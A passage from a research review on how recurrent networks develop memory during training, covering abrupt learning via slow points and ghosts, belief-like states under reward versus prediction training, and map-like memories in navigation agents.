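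The researchers looked for slow points in these networks throughout training. In the faster network, the slow points rearranged within a few epochs, just before accuracy rose, and later training only refined the new arrangement. The slower network changed twice. At epoch 800 its loss spiked briefly and then returned to its old level, but a second arm of slow points had appeared. A flat loss curve can therefore hide lasting changes inside a network. Around epoch 2,500 the slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, which can hold two numbers, and the network began to solve the task.

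Haputhanthri and colleagues also compared each weight update with the direction from the current weights to the final ones. The two aligned better than chance during the search, and much more closely after the jump. They conclude that the early gradient is small and also points in a poor direction. But the measure somewhat favors later updates, because those updates lead directly to the final weights.

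To see whether the jump requires a bifurcation, they trained 100 networks with rank-one recurrent weights, whose dynamics without input reduce to a single variable. Of these, 97 learned the task by developing a nearly flat stretch where the variable hardly moves, forming an approximate line attractor that covers the possible sums. About a fifth of the 97 had only one fixed point during and after this growth, so no bifurcation had created their memory. Accuracy tended to be higher when the flat stretch was longer, but it had no clear relationship to the number of fixed points.

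If slow activity is what the search has to find, rewarding it directly should shorten the search. The researchers added a penalty on how much a chosen group of units changes from one step to the next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TCR}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left(x_i[t]-x_i[t-1]\right)^2.$$

Temporal consistency regularization compares neighboring steps, so it provides a learning signal that doesn't have to travel back across the whole delay. Applying it to half the units shortened the search, and stronger penalties shortened it further.

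The penalty made the biggest difference in networks with strong random connections. Their task was to determine which of two channels had delivered more pulses, much as the listening agent compares sounds from two sides. Without the penalty, none of 20 networks got past the search phase in 30,000 epochs, while 14 of 20 with it learned the task. The penalty also sped up the search in long short-term memory networks. But it helped little when a network started close to a solution, and strong penalties often slowed learning after the jump. It may also be harmful in tasks that require rapid changes in activity.

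### Abrupt learning without a bifurcation

A network can have slow dynamics without a fixed point. Suppose a stable and an unstable fixed point move together, meet and disappear, which is a saddle-node bifurcation. Just after this, states still move slowly through the place where the two points were. This slow region is a ghost. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, showed that the motion near a ghost approximately follows an equation with a single parameter r:

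$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt}=r+\kappa^2.$$

There are two fixed points if r is negative and none if r is positive. When r is positive, a state starting at κ = 0 takes time π/(2√r) to reach large values, so dividing r by four doubles that time.

They trained this one-parameter system to keep its output off until time T and then on until 2T, with the output turning on when κ escapes. The loss is the length of time for which the output is wrong. As long as the output turns on before 2T, this is

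$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\left|\,T-\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\,\right|,$$

which is zero at r\* = π²/(4T²). The slope has size π/(4r^{3/2}), so it is 32 times as steep at r\* as at 10r\*. As r falls toward r\*, each update is larger than the one before. The table shows the result for T = 100, starting at 10r\* with a small learning rate.

| Share of learning time elapsed | Delay before the output turns on | Loss |
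|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 68 |
| 50% | 36 | 64 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 75 | 25 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

Half the improvement in the delay comes in the last few percent of the time. r stays positive throughout, so no fixed point appears or disappears. The linear networks that Bordelon and colleagues studied speed up in a similar way.

The steep slope also makes learning fragile. If r falls below r\*/4, the output never turns on within the trial, so a small change in r doesn't affect the loss and the gradient is exactly zero. For T = 100, a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough for a single update to move r from its best value into this flat region. This threshold is proportional to T⁻⁵, so doubling the delay makes it 32 times smaller.

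Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in rank-one networks trained on this task. At a suitable learning rate, a ghost formed as the loss dropped, and the network had one fixed point throughout. At a higher rate, the network went through a saddle-node bifurcation and stopped learning. In another experiment, 48 of 100 networks were stuck in the flat zone after 6,000 epochs. Making their output respond less steeply to the hidden state restored a usable gradient, and the networks recovered. Full-rank networks tolerated learning rates nearly 100 times as high but could still get stuck.

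### Telling a ghost from a stable state

The two explanations can apply to different parts of the same training run. Dinc and colleagues trained a rank-two network to remember which of two cues it had seen and respond after a delay. At the first large drop in the loss, a bifurcation created two stable states, one for each response. The network could now distinguish the cues but answered too early. At the second drop, two ghosts formed, one for each cue, and delayed the response.

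A ghost and a stable state can produce almost the same behavior over a trial of normal length. A delay much longer than any in training would distinguish them, because the network stays in a stable state and keeps the memory, but leaves a ghost after a roughly fixed time. Comparing closely spaced checkpoints around the jump can also help. A bifurcation changes the number of fixed points or their stability. If a ghost forms without a bifurcation, the fixed points stay the same while the lowest speed in the slow region falls toward zero. The search for fixed points has to be precise enough to distinguish a very low speed from zero.

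### Learning that ends chaos

Networks with strong random connections often start out chaotic: tiny differences in their state grow until they obscure any record of earlier inputs. In *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vaidya (2026) worked out how learning can end this chaos. The network's output feeds back into its units, and the network learns to produce a constant target value by changing only its output weights. As the output grows, the feedback increasingly suppresses the chaotic fluctuations.

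For the connection strength that Vaidya simulated, the theory predicts that the fluctuations disappear when the output reaches a fifth of its target. The learning rate affects when this happens, but not the output at which it happens. Simulations with 5,000 units agreed with the prediction. The 33 runs started learning at different times, which the theory doesn't capture. After the runs were aligned in time, their average closely followed the predicted curve.

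The transition is a bifurcation in the equations for the network's average behavior, and a gradual change in the output weights is enough to cause it. The task requires no memory and the recurrent weights never change, so the result shows that learning can take a large network from chaos to stability, but not that the network then learns to remember.

### Supplying stable states before training

If networks learn slowly because they must first develop several stable states, providing those states in advance should help. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*. They ran each network from hidden states produced by many different input sequences, under the same constant input, and counted the distinct end states it reached. Before training, most standard networks reached only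 one. On tasks that required remembering particular inputs, the loss began to fall only when this number rose.

Their "warmup" adjusts the weights before training, typically for 100 gradient steps, so that different input sequences lead to different end states. They then trained networks to reproduce the first number in sequences of 50, 300 or 600 numbers. After 50 epochs, the average squared error was above 0.5 for the standard networks and below 0.001 for the warmed-up ones.

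This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the network's dynamics and learning improved. But warmup changes many weights and may also help in other ways. The count also can't always distinguish stable states from slowly decaying ones. The researchers usually ran the network for 2,000 steps and counted end states more than 0.0001 apart as different. Two states that started 1 apart would still count as different if the gap between them shrank by 0.4% per step.

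Warmup did not help networks classify images of handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time in scrambled order, and it made two of the standard architectures less accurate. A limited set of stable states can preserve a few distinctions for a long time, but it stores finely graded information poorly. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore tried warming up only half of each layer, which kept the benefit for long-term memory and restored accuracy on the images.

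### What is known about agents trained on reward

The search-and-comprehension experiments, the ghost experiments and the bifurcation experiments of Eisenmann and colleagues all used supervised training, in which the network receives the correct output. Vaidya also supplied a target. The warmup study includes a test in which agents learn from reward, using recurrent Q-learning. In this T-maze, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor, and the agent sees nothing useful in between. It receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for hitting a wall.

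In a corridor of length 200, the number of distinct end states in gated recurrent networks rose along with the agents' reward. Warmup sped up learning, especially in longer corridors. At length 200, every warmed-up architecture found the best policy before any standard one did, apart from a type of LSTM with a special initialization of its own. So developing a lasting memory seems to be a bottleneck for reward-trained agents too, at least in this maze. But the published curves average several agents, so they don't show whether memory appeared suddenly in each one or whether a bifurcation caused it.

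Reward can also jump when memory improves only gradually. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so remembering the sign slightly better can reverse its choice at the junction and sharply raise its reward. An agent may also already remember the sign but earn little because it rarely reaches the junction. To find out when memory forms, one would have to examine individual agents at successive checkpoints, treating each agent and its environment as one system.

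## Belief-like states under reward training and prediction training

Reward training encourages a recurrent network to remember something only if this helps it estimate or earn reward, while prediction training encourages it to remember whatever improves its forecasts of observations. Two copies of the same network, one trained each way in the same environment, could therefore end up remembering different things.

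### Mutual information in Q-learning agents

In an early benchmark for reward training, Lambrechts and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent Q-learning agents and periodically measured how much information the agents' hidden states contained about the belief state. They compared five architectures: the LSTM, the GRU, a simplified gated unit, and two "bistable" cells, whose units can settle in either of two stable states.

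Some agents learned the T-maze from the warmup experiments. In this maze, a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. In a stochastic version, each step has a 30% chance of going in a random direction. In another environment, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a mountainous map and sees only a noisy reading of its altitude, which also determines its reward. A harder version starts the agent facing an unknown direction.

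Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated it with a second network, D, that receives a hidden state h and a belief b. D learns to give high scores to pairs from the same moment and low scores to shuffled pairs, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[D(h,b)\big]-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{D(h,b)}\big].$$

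With unlimited data, this quantity is a lower bound on the true mutual information. In Mountain Hike the exact belief is too hard to compute, so D received a set of sampled positions instead.

Return and mutual information rose together during training in every environment:

| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation | Information in successful agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 | At least 5 bits |
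| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 | At least 5 bits |
| Stochastic T-maze, length 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 | At least 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 | Higher on average than in other agents |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 | Return climbs steeply between 2.5 and 4.5 bits |

The shorter T-maze has 51 positions and two possible signs, which gives 51 × 2 = 102 states. An agent that always knows its state therefore has log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits of information about it. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits.

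This is far more than the agent needs to choose its actions. It can see when it has reached the junction, so it only has to remember the sign, which takes one bit. The other 5.7 bits describe its position in the corridor. But a Q-learning network also has to estimate discounted reward, and with a discount factor of 0.98 the value of the best action rises from about 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction. To estimate these values correctly, the network has to track how far it has come. What reward training preserves therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task. The total number of bits can also be misleading, since an agent could have more than 5 bits of information about its position and none about the sign.

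The bistable cells did best in the T-maze, but one of them was among the worst in Mountain Hike with an unknown direction, where the agent needs graded estimates. This fits the finding from the warmup experiments that stable states store a few distinctions well but finely graded information poorly.

A rising estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the network is storing more information. Early in training, an agent that keeps bumping into walls near its starting point visits few states, so there is less information for its memory to hold. Limited exploration can't fully explain the rise, because the estimate also rose on histories generated by a fully random policy. True mutual information depends only on whether different beliefs lead to different hidden states, however small the difference. A network with random weights might give every history a slightly different hidden state and so contain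 all the information from the start, like the fading trace that Eberhard and colleagues studied. D would not detect such small differences, so part of the rise probably comes from information becoming easier to extract.

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether the agents kept information about everything or only what they needed by adding hidden variables that had no effect on the reward. Each of these variables drifted at random, and the agent received a noisy reading of it at every step. Over training, the GRU's hidden state came to carry more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. In the T-maze, both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy and its reward had stopped rising.

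With four irrelevant variables added to the T-maze, the network's hidden state still carried more information about them than about the maze. Some of this information requires no memory. The exact estimate of such a variable soon gives the latest reading a weight of 0.62, so the current input alone carries a good deal of information about the belief.

### Three tests on networks that learn value

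A network can also learn from reward without choosing any actions. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained GRUs to estimate discounted future reward in two tasks from experiments on mice. In the first task, a reward, a drop of liquid, always arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds after an odor. The second task is the same except that the reward is omitted on 10% of trials. The network receives only odors and rewards as input, in steps of 0.2 seconds, and learns from errors in its reward estimates, much as in Q-learning.

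In the first task, a late reward is less surprising than an early one, because the reward has to come eventually. In the second, a long wait also suggests that the trial has no reward. The probability of this rises from 10% to about 21% after ten steps without a reward, so a late reward is more surprising than an early one. Earlier experiments had found this reversal in the activity of the mice's dopamine neurons. The trained networks' prediction errors showed the same reversal and were almost identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs.

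Hennig and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states themselves resembled beliefs. For a statistical test, they fitted a linear map from the network's 50 units to the 25-dimensional belief vector. The map explained 61% of the variance in the first task and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% before training. For a functional test, they used a linear decoder to identify the true state of the task from the hidden states. The decoder's performance came close to the limit set by the exact beliefs.

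The dynamical test measured how the hidden state changes when nothing happens. Between trials, an agent with exact beliefs keeps the same belief until the next odor, so this belief is a fixed point. After an odor in the second task, the belief should return to this point once the last possible reward time has passed, at 14 steps. After a reward, it should return in about 10 steps. All the trained networks took longer to return after an odor than after a reward. Every network trained on the first task, where an odor is always followed by a reward, also took longer to return after an odor than every network trained on the second task.

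The dynamical test was the most informative. Hennig and colleagues trained only a linear readout on networks with suitably scaled random weights. These networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear map could also recover the beliefs from them. But their activity took about 200 steps to return to its fixed point after either an odor or a reward. A random network can preserve enough of its history to pass the first two tests without learning anything about the task.

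The test is still rather lenient because its summary statistic only compares two durations. A network could get their order right while updating its state quite differently from a Bayes filter.

Networks with only two units could learn the value function of a task with 25 hidden states, but they were much less belief-like than larger networks on the first two tests. This makes sense because the training target is a single number at each step. Larger networks stored more of the belief than the task required, so a good linear fit in a large network doesn't show that the task needed the full belief.

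In a third task, the reward stayed either small or large for five trials at a time, and the network had to infer which kind of block it was in. Its activity settled into a different state for each kind. After a long enough time without input, the activity drifted from both states to a single fixed point, so the two states only looked like fixed points. The memory lasted as long as the waits in training, and the network didn't need it for longer than that.

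### Inferring the rules of a new episode

Some agents face an environment whose rules change from one episode to the next. An episode might involve a coin with an unknown bias or two slot machines with unknown payouts. The hidden variable stays fixed during the episode, and the agent has to infer it from experience. Training across many such episodes is called meta-learning.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, each with 20-step episodes and a known optimal solution. For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the best forecast of heads after s heads in n flips is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The forecast is 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after five of each, but another head should raise it to 0.60 in the first case and only 0.54 in the second. A network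 that stored only its current forecast would treat these histories as the same and make worse predictions later, so it also has to remember how much evidence it has seen.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Across checkpoints, their behavior approached the optimum in a similar way in different training runs, although it improved earlier in training for some parts of the episode than for others.

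Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the LSTM and the optimal agent. They reduced the LSTM's state to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's summary, then trained another network to translate between the two. If an agent behaves the same way after its state is replaced by a translation of the other agent's state, the two agents are performing similar computations. The trained networks' states translated well, and the outputs produced from the translated states stayed close to the originals. However, untrained networks' states often matched the optimal agent's at least as well, probably for the same reason that random networks passed two of Hennig and colleagues' tests.

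In these experiments, the coin forecaster learns from prediction errors and the slot-machine player learns from reward, but both come to track the evidence that an optimal agent would track. In the slot-machine tasks, the reward is also the observation that reveals the hidden payouts, so predicting well and earning reward require much the same information.

### How much of a belief control requires

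In other tasks, an agent may need only part of the belief. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a recurrent controller only needs to track how the best achievable future cost would change with a small change in each state variable. Control theorists call this gradient the co-state.

In the task of bringing a moving mass to rest, the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, so the co-state is a fixed linear function of position and velocity. If the sensors had Gaussian noise, the best force would still depend only on the agent's best estimate of these variables, not on its uncertainty. The listening agent, however, has to track its uncertainty to decide whether to listen again.

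When the co-state is a linear function of the best estimate, a linear probe can't show which of the two a network has learned. Leeftink and colleagues therefore used a simple nonlinear model of a neuron, with two variables, of which the agent saw only the voltage. Along 500 optimal trajectories, a linear function of the true state explained 87% of the variance in the calculated co-state. A linear probe of a network would have to explain more than this to show that the network encoded more than the state.

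Networks trained on reward alone estimated the hidden variable, but there was little evidence that most of them represented the value gradient as such. Their hidden states predicted the true state well, with 81% to 96% of the variance explained. A linear map from the same hidden states explained 87% of the variance in the value gradient for the GRU and only 73% for the LSTM. The exception was S6, the recurrent layer used in Mamba, at 91%.

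Leeftink and colleagues then added a loss that trained the hidden state to match the gradient of a separate value network. The co-state score rose to 95% for the GRU and 93% for the LSTM, and the hidden states predicted the true state better. The extra loss also improved returns in simulations of walking robots. Reward training had evidently left out useful information that these networks had room to store.

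### When reward does not teach the state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies tasks in which reward often fails to produce any state estimate. In one of them, an episode is a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the agent wins if the number of 1s is even at the end. At each step, there is a one-half probability that the agent gets to choose the symbol; otherwise the environment draws it at random. The agent sees every symbol but has to keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. An agent that remembers the whole sequence can work out the hidden state exactly, so the task tests memory and state tracking but not probabilistic beliefs.

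An agent that plays perfectly wins 75% of the time. If it chooses the last symbol, it can always make the count even, and otherwise it has a 50% chance of winning. Random play wins 50% of the time, or two thirds of the best possible rate.

In the counting task, if the agent forgets even one of the environment's random symbols, remembering the others doesn't help it tell whether the total is even. In the listening task, every sound the agent remembers improves its estimate. Reward can therefore strengthen a listening agent's memory gradually, while a counting agent has to remember almost everything before its reward improves. Allchin suggests a related difficulty, that a single later random symbol can hide the effect of an early action on the final reward.

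Agents trained with A2C, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, did no better than random play, and a linear probe could not decode the state. Five times as much training did not help. The architecture was not the problem, because a GRU trained directly on the correct state learned to track it perfectly. PPO agents reached about 80% of the best possible success rate, and the state was partly decodable.

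More training did help in a task where the agent wins if the final binary number is divisible by 3. The A2C agents improved from 51% to 95% of the best possible rate. Over the same period, the probe's accuracy rose from 2 to 34 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state.

Allchin also trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated tasks. In 103 of them, no symbol ever leads two different states to the same next state, so the effect of an early symbol never disappears. Agents failed to develop an adequate state estimate in 86 of these 103 tasks, compared with 20 of the other 50. The agents averaged at least 85% of the best possible success rate in only two of these 106 failures. High reward without an adequate state estimate was therefore rare, as one would expect from the theorems about low regret.

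The reverse also happened in a task where the agent wins if the sequence ends in 1000. The probe did 62 percentage points better than guessing, but the agents reached only 41% of the best possible rate. They may have encoded the state without learning how to act on it.

### The shape of a set of beliefs

Prediction training allows a more detailed test. In a listening task with three doors, the tiger stays put at each step with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other doors with probability 0.05. A sound then points to the tiger's door with probability 0.85 and to each of the others with probability 0.075. The belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle.

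| Sounds so far | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 1, 1 | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 1, 2 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| 2, 1 | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Because the tiger can move, the order of the sounds matters, and each longer sequence adds more points. A new sound pulls every possible belief toward one corner, so the full set contains three smaller, distorted copies of itself and forms a fractal. The shape formed by all the beliefs a process can produce is called its belief geometry. Researchers can test whether a network represents this geometry by looking for a single linear map, plus a constant, that takes the network's activations after every history to the corresponding belief.

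In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next symbol in this process, known as Mess3, and in two others. The linear map reproduced the triangle and the fractal pattern inside it for the trained networks, but fitted networks with random weights poorly.

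No finite hidden Markov model can generate the other two processes, Bloch Walk and Moon. A single quantum bit of memory can generate Bloch Walk, but no finite quantum memory can generate Moon. Yet a vector of two or three numbers is enough to predict each process. Both are examples of the systems Singh and colleagues described in 2004, which have a finite predictive state but no finite POMDP. The networks only have to update a few real numbers, and nothing physically quantum happens in them. The linear map recovered the predicted shape for these processes too.

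Riechers and colleagues refitted the map at each epoch of training on Bloch Walk to follow how the geometry develops. The geometry emerged gradually from a formless cloud. For both the LSTM and the transformer, the error fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs. It fell along with the loss on held-out sequences, and fastest when that loss was falling fastest.

Riechers and colleagues also tested whether the networks instead approximated the process using only the last three symbols. The beliefs of this approximation fitted poorly throughout training. They then compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding points recovered from the network. The angles agreed almost perfectly for the minimal model (R² between 0.99 and 1.00 across the three processes), but much less well for the three-symbol approximation (R² between 0.36 and 0.56 on Bloch Walk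 and Moon).

This comparison doesn't rule out a network that uses only the last three symbols. The three-symbol model treats most of its contexts as completely separate states, pointing in perpendicular directions, so it would also fit poorly if the network used only those symbols but stored just the probabilities they imply. A more direct test would compare histories that share their last three symbols but differ earlier and lead to different exact beliefs.

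Another reason prediction training finds the geometry so reliably is that the probabilities of the next symbol in Mess3 and Bloch Walk determine the whole belief, just as the probability of the next sound does in the two-door listening task. In Bloch Walk, for example, each symbol's probability is a linear function of one of two belief coordinates and stays between about 0.18 and 0.32. Any network that predicts the next symbol accurately must therefore have the information that determines the belief by its last layer. This makes the two processes easy cases. The coin forecaster has a harder task because it must distinguish histories that lead to the same current forecast.

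Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the method to data from two interacting agents, where each agent's output is the other's input. They proved that an observer's beliefs about the two agents can be stored separately if they start out independent. For example, if each agent has three memory states and one agent chooses between two actions, storing the beliefs jointly takes up to 17 dimensions, while storing them separately takes only 7.

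Transformers trained to predict the next symbol used this separation. By the end of training, linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied, so the network was using the encoded belief. The intervention did not work well for every process they tried. These networks observed agents but had no actions or rewards of their own.

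### Adding a prediction loss to an agent

If prediction reliably produces beliefs, an agent could learn from reward and prediction together. In 2018 Guo and colleagues trained recurrent networks to predict future observations in three-dimensional mazes. The networks' memory encoded both the agent's position and its uncertainty about that position. In 2019 Gregor and colleagues gave a reinforcement-learning agent a generative model that predicted several steps ahead. The agent's memory captured the layout of the environment, and the agent learned several tasks from less experience than agents trained on reward alone.

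An extra prediction loss gives the network an error to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare. But the network can only learn about a hidden variable this way if the variable affects the observations. In Allchin's task of making the number of 1s even, the environment's symbols are equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the count is, so tracking the count wouldn't help predict them. When Allchin added a loss for predicting each symbol, it didn't help, and it sometimes lowered the reward.

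Allchin then changed how much the observations revealed. In a task where the agent wins if the final number is divisible by 5, the agent received an extra symbol at each step and also had to predict it. The symbol identified the hidden state with probability β and was otherwise random.

| Training | Share of best possible reward | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0, with prediction loss | – | 14 points |
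| β = 0.1, reward only | 0.90 | 38 points |
| β = 0.1, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 47 points |

Most of the improvement came from the more informative observations. The prediction loss added a little and made training more consistent. It helped more on sequences much longer than those in training, raising the average share of the best possible reward from 0.61 to 0.80, but there were only five training runs and their results varied widely.

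### What each objective selects

The two objectives favor the same information in the listening task, but it is easy to construct cases where they don't:

| Hidden quantity | Useful for predicting observations? | Useful for earning reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the tiger | Yes | Yes |
| Phase of a color pattern on the doors, unrelated to the tiger | Yes | No |
| Whether the number of random 1s is even, when this decides the reward | No | Yes |

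The last row assumes that the agent doesn't have to predict its reward. If the reward is one of the observations the agent must predict, prediction training also encourages it to track the count, though through the same sparse signal as reward training.

The best evidence that reward training discards information comes from Lambrechts and colleagues, who measured a decline in agents' information about irrelevant variables. However, some of that information remained, and they tested only one algorithm in two families of small environments. Hennig and colleagues also showed that small networks can learn value without representing most of the belief, but their tasks had no actions. Mikulik and colleagues trained agents on both reward and prediction, but the tasks and network sizes also differed, so their results can't isolate the effect of the objective.

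The evidence on belief geometry also doesn't show whether reward training produces the same shapes as prediction training. Riechers and colleagues and Ehrlich and colleagues trained their networks only on prediction, while Allchin's reward-trained agents had no uncertainty to represent. To compare the two objectives, researchers would need to train the same recurrent network on each, using a task with noisy observations and beliefs they can calculate exactly.

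The agent's behavior would complicate this comparison. In the two-door listening task, an optimal agent opens a door as soon as one side leads by two sounds, and the problem then resets. It therefore encounters only five beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97. A network that predicts long sequences of sounds encounters many more beliefs. If the reward-trained network then showed a cruder geometry, the cause might be its objective or its limited experience. Researchers could separate these explanations by training both networks on the same histories, including long sequences that continue after an optimal agent would have opened a door.

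## Maps and plans in agents trained to navigate

An agent moving through a building often can't see where it is, how the rooms connect or where it has already been. In a simulator, researchers know all three exactly and can compare them with what the agent's network contains. This makes navigation one of the best places to look for a world model, as long as we distinguish what the agent had to work out for itself from what its designers supplied.

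### A blind agent's memory of a house

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step, the agent receives the coordinates of the goal, its own position and its heading, all relative to where it started. It is not given the layout of the house, and it discovers a wall only by failing to move forward. It can move forward 25 cm, turn by 10° or stop, and it must stop within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

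The network is an LSTM trained with PPO for about two billion steps. At each step the reward is the reduction in walking distance to the goal along the shortest open route, with a bonus for arriving. This gives the agent a lot of information during training, because even a step that brings it closer to the goal in a straight line is penalized if it lengthens that route. The agent gets no reward signal at test time, and the test houses are new to it.

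The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of test episodes, with a path efficiency of 62.9%. Efficiency in an episode is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the agent fails. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets scored 46%, even when an oracle chose which way it turned. An agent with a depth camera scored 83%.

When Wijmans and colleagues let the network use only its latest observation, success fell to nearly zero. Performance kept improving as they extended this window of observations to about 1,000 steps. The network had not trained with a limited window, which makes short windows look worse than they are. But agents trained with a window of 256 steps, the longest the researchers could manage, also performed worse than agents with unlimited memory.

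The network also learned to detect collisions, although it has no sensor for them. A linear probe on the hidden state could classify with 98% accuracy whether the last move had hit a wall. Detecting a collision requires comparing two successive positions, as does estimating velocity in the control task.

To find out what else the memory contained, the researchers copied the first agent's final hidden state, after it had reached the goal, into a second agent at the original starting point. They had trained this second agent to make the same trip starting with such a memory.

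| Agent | Memory at the start | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First | Empty | 62.9% |
| Second | Empty | About 72% |
| Second | From an untrained network taken along the same route | About 72% |
| Second | From the first agent | 85.0% |

The memory's contents thus account for about 13 of the 22 points gained. Some of the rest arises because the second agent attempted only trips that the first had completed. Counting only those trips would raise the first agent's score to about 66%.

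The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return trip, and it helped the second agent avoid detours. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% of the first agent's routes contained at least one loop, and the average loop took 101 steps. The first agent's past positions were harder to decode when they lay on a loop, so its memory seems to keep only what matters for reaching the goal.

However, the memory could hold a simplified route rather than a map. Both agents always know their coordinates, so a short list of points to pass through would be enough for the trip out and the trip back, and leaving out the loops would produce the shortcuts. The second agent sometimes crossed space that the first had never visited, but it stayed close to the first agent's path. On trips where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest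 point on the first's, or just over one step. On the return trip, this distance was 0.55 m.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan of the area within 2.5 m of the agent's route. The overlap between the predicted and true open space, divided by their combined area, averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the decoder used the memory of an untrained network. The decoder supplied part of this information itself. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel one, because houses have corridors. A decoder given the agent's exact route instead of its memory would be a more demanding comparison.

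In another test, which comes closer to examining how actions change the world, the researchers gave the second agent the transplanted memory but no position readings. It often completed trips of up to 5 m, which required it to track how each move changed its position, including when a wall blocked the move. But the researchers had trained it specifically for this, so the skill may come from that training rather than from the transplanted memory.

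Two variations changed how much of the layout the agent had to remember. Agents trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, could store the layout in their weights. They learned nearly the shortest routes there but always failed in new houses. Agents with a depth camera could see the walls, so they had less reason to remember them, and the evidence that they formed a map was mixed. The floor-plan overlap was slightly lower for trained networks than for untrained ones (40.1% against 42.9%), but a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked space was higher for the trained ones (61.8% against 53.1%).

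### Routes through random mazes

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) also hid the agent's position. Their agent, a GRU with 128 units, has much the same task as the maze agents of Li, Wu and colleagues. It has a 3 × 3 view and makes repeated attempts at a random 10 × 10 maze, keeping its hidden state from one attempt to the next.

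Li and Liu trained the network with an evolution strategy. In each generation they tested about 100,000 slightly altered copies of it on 200 new mazes, ranked the copies by the length of their last successful route, and shifted the network's weights toward those of the better copies. In 10,000 unseen mazes, the trained agent reached the goal 96% of the time, and its final routes were close to the shortest possible.

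Here too, the agent and its maze settled into closed loops, though the pull toward them was weak. Small disturbances typically shrank at a rate of 0.004 per step, halving in about 170 steps. In untrained networks, disturbances typically grew, doubling in about 25 steps.

To compare hidden states with behavior, Li and Liu turned each route into a 21 × 21 image in which pixels near the route are bright. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of directions, one in each dataset, along which the data are most correlated. The first ten pairs had correlations above 0.8. In a comparison network that produced the right actions but had otherwise random activity, only the first few correlations were strong. The trained network's hidden state therefore reflects more of the route than just the next move.

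The images show where the agent went but not where the obstacles were, so they are not a map of the maze, and a network that stored only a route could score well. The sampling also made a match more likely, because Li and Liu replayed observations from a good route to the network from many random starting states and kept only the runs in which it produced that route's actions.

Li and Liu tested causation by transplanting hidden states into agents new to a maze, an experiment that Li, Wu and colleagues later reported with the same results. The agents learned the maze about five times as fast, and the benefit depended on the directions in the hidden state most correlated with the route. Li and Liu also state that disturbing these directions doubles path length and halves success, but the convergence times support only the weaker conclusion that an agent without this information has to learn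 the maze at its usual speed.

### Remembering where the food was

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to survive for thousands of steps in a much larger arena. The arena, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid with lakes, predators and patches of cows, which the agent eats. A patch runs out for a while after the agent feeds there, so the agent has to leave and come back later. The agent sees an area of 9 × 11 squares around itself and its own levels of health, food, water and energy. The reward is 0.5 per step when all four levels are above half their maximum, and falls by 0.2 for each one that drops below.

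The agent was a GRU with 512 units, trained by PPO. In a new arena, it first explored in widening loops, then began returning to food patches by direct routes. Agents without recurrence did much worse and often got stuck in small loops.

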